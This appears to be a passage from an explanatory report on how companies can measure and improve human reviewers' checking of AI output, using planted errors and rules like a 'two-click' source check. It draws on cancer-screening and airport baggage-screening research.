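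Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result from a laboratory imitation of cancer screening. Either two people searched each image, or one person did and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target. With the added images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Two earlier studies that Chen and Howe review, one of them with baggage screeners, inserted bursts of frequent targets and found that people did get better at this.

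According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. So there is better evidence that planted errors measure checking than that they improve it.

### What can go wrong

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged 34% of the false threats unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that visual flaws in the images raised the catch rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered more. Leaving out simple, uncluttered bags, which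 a real attacker would probably avoid, lowered the catch rate by about ten points.

The teaching-video study shows how the same thing can happen with AI output. The researchers kept only errors that experts could find from the video itself. But one biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of a type of cell division, rather than before division begins. The AI pointed out this error, which all 12 experts had missed in their first ratings. The 44% catch rate does not cover errors like this one, which take subject knowledge to recognise.

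A manager can make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes that the AI made in past work. These will still be somewhat too easy to catch, since someone must have caught them. Errors found only after a customer complained make a better test, because a reviewer has already missed them.

Reviewers who keep finding planted errors may also become more careful, as the students in the simulator experiments did after an early failure, and the test will then overestimate how well they normally check. Planting errors at a rate close to the AI's own reduces this problem. The manager can also look for this change by comparing the time reviewers spend on each summary before and during the test.

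The effect may fade as people learn to recognise the test. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over four years, either because screeners improved or because they became familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. A company should retire an error once any reviewer knows about it, since reviewers talk to each other.

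A planted error can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only when the system plants them may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no planted threat. A reviewer who learns that an error was planted could similarly assume the rest of the summary is fine, which is another reason to have someone check the original.

Staff who discover that their manager secretly gave them false information may stop trusting the manager and the AI. Chen and Howe told participants about the added images because they thought they could not deceive professional radiologists. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them but not which bags contained false threats. That arrangement would suit most workplaces. Staff should know that the test exists, how often it happens and how the company will use the scores. Some will check more carefully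 as a result, but a secret test would probably not stay secret for long.

### Rules that count checks

A company may find it easier to require a set number of checks than to test its reviewers. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, suggest a "two-click rule" for decisions about health, money, law or civic matters. People would open at least two primary sources behind any AI answer, and institutions such as schools, hospitals and courts would adopt the rule as policy.

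The rule demands effort, and a person can satisfy it by opening two pages and closing them again. It still has some value, because insisting on primary sources rules out pages that copied one another, and opening a link will often reveal that a reference is invented. Aral and colleagues also cite an audit in which 50% to 90% of chatbots' statements lacked full support from the sources they cited. Someone who reads the cited passages could catch many of those statements.

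The rule is weaker when the source makes the same mistake as the AI, or when it is accurate but doesn't settle the question. The sources behind an answer are also likely to support it, so opening them can easily become a way to confirm the answer. The number two is arbitrary, because one source is enough if it settles the question, and two pages about Venezuela's forests don't settle it.

Aral and colleagues also want people to keep a list of the AI's citations or a screenshot of its answer, with a note that they used AI. These records let an auditor see what the person had in front of them, but they don't show that a check succeeded. A stricter rule would have reviewers copy out the passage that settles a claim or mark the claim as unsettled. An auditor could then read a random sample of the passages and judge whether they settle the claims.

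Airports' minimum catch rates come closest to requiring success. But a screener could meet the minimum by reporting every bag, and Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because many rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A company that sets a minimum catch rate should also set a maximum false-alarm rate, and should apply both to teams unless it has enough cases to judge individuals.

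Planted errors can also test the two-click rule. A company could apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of its staff and plant the same share of errors in everyone's work. If the rule raises the catch rate without many more false alarms, it is worth the extra time. If staff open more pages but don't catch more errors, the company should drop the rule.
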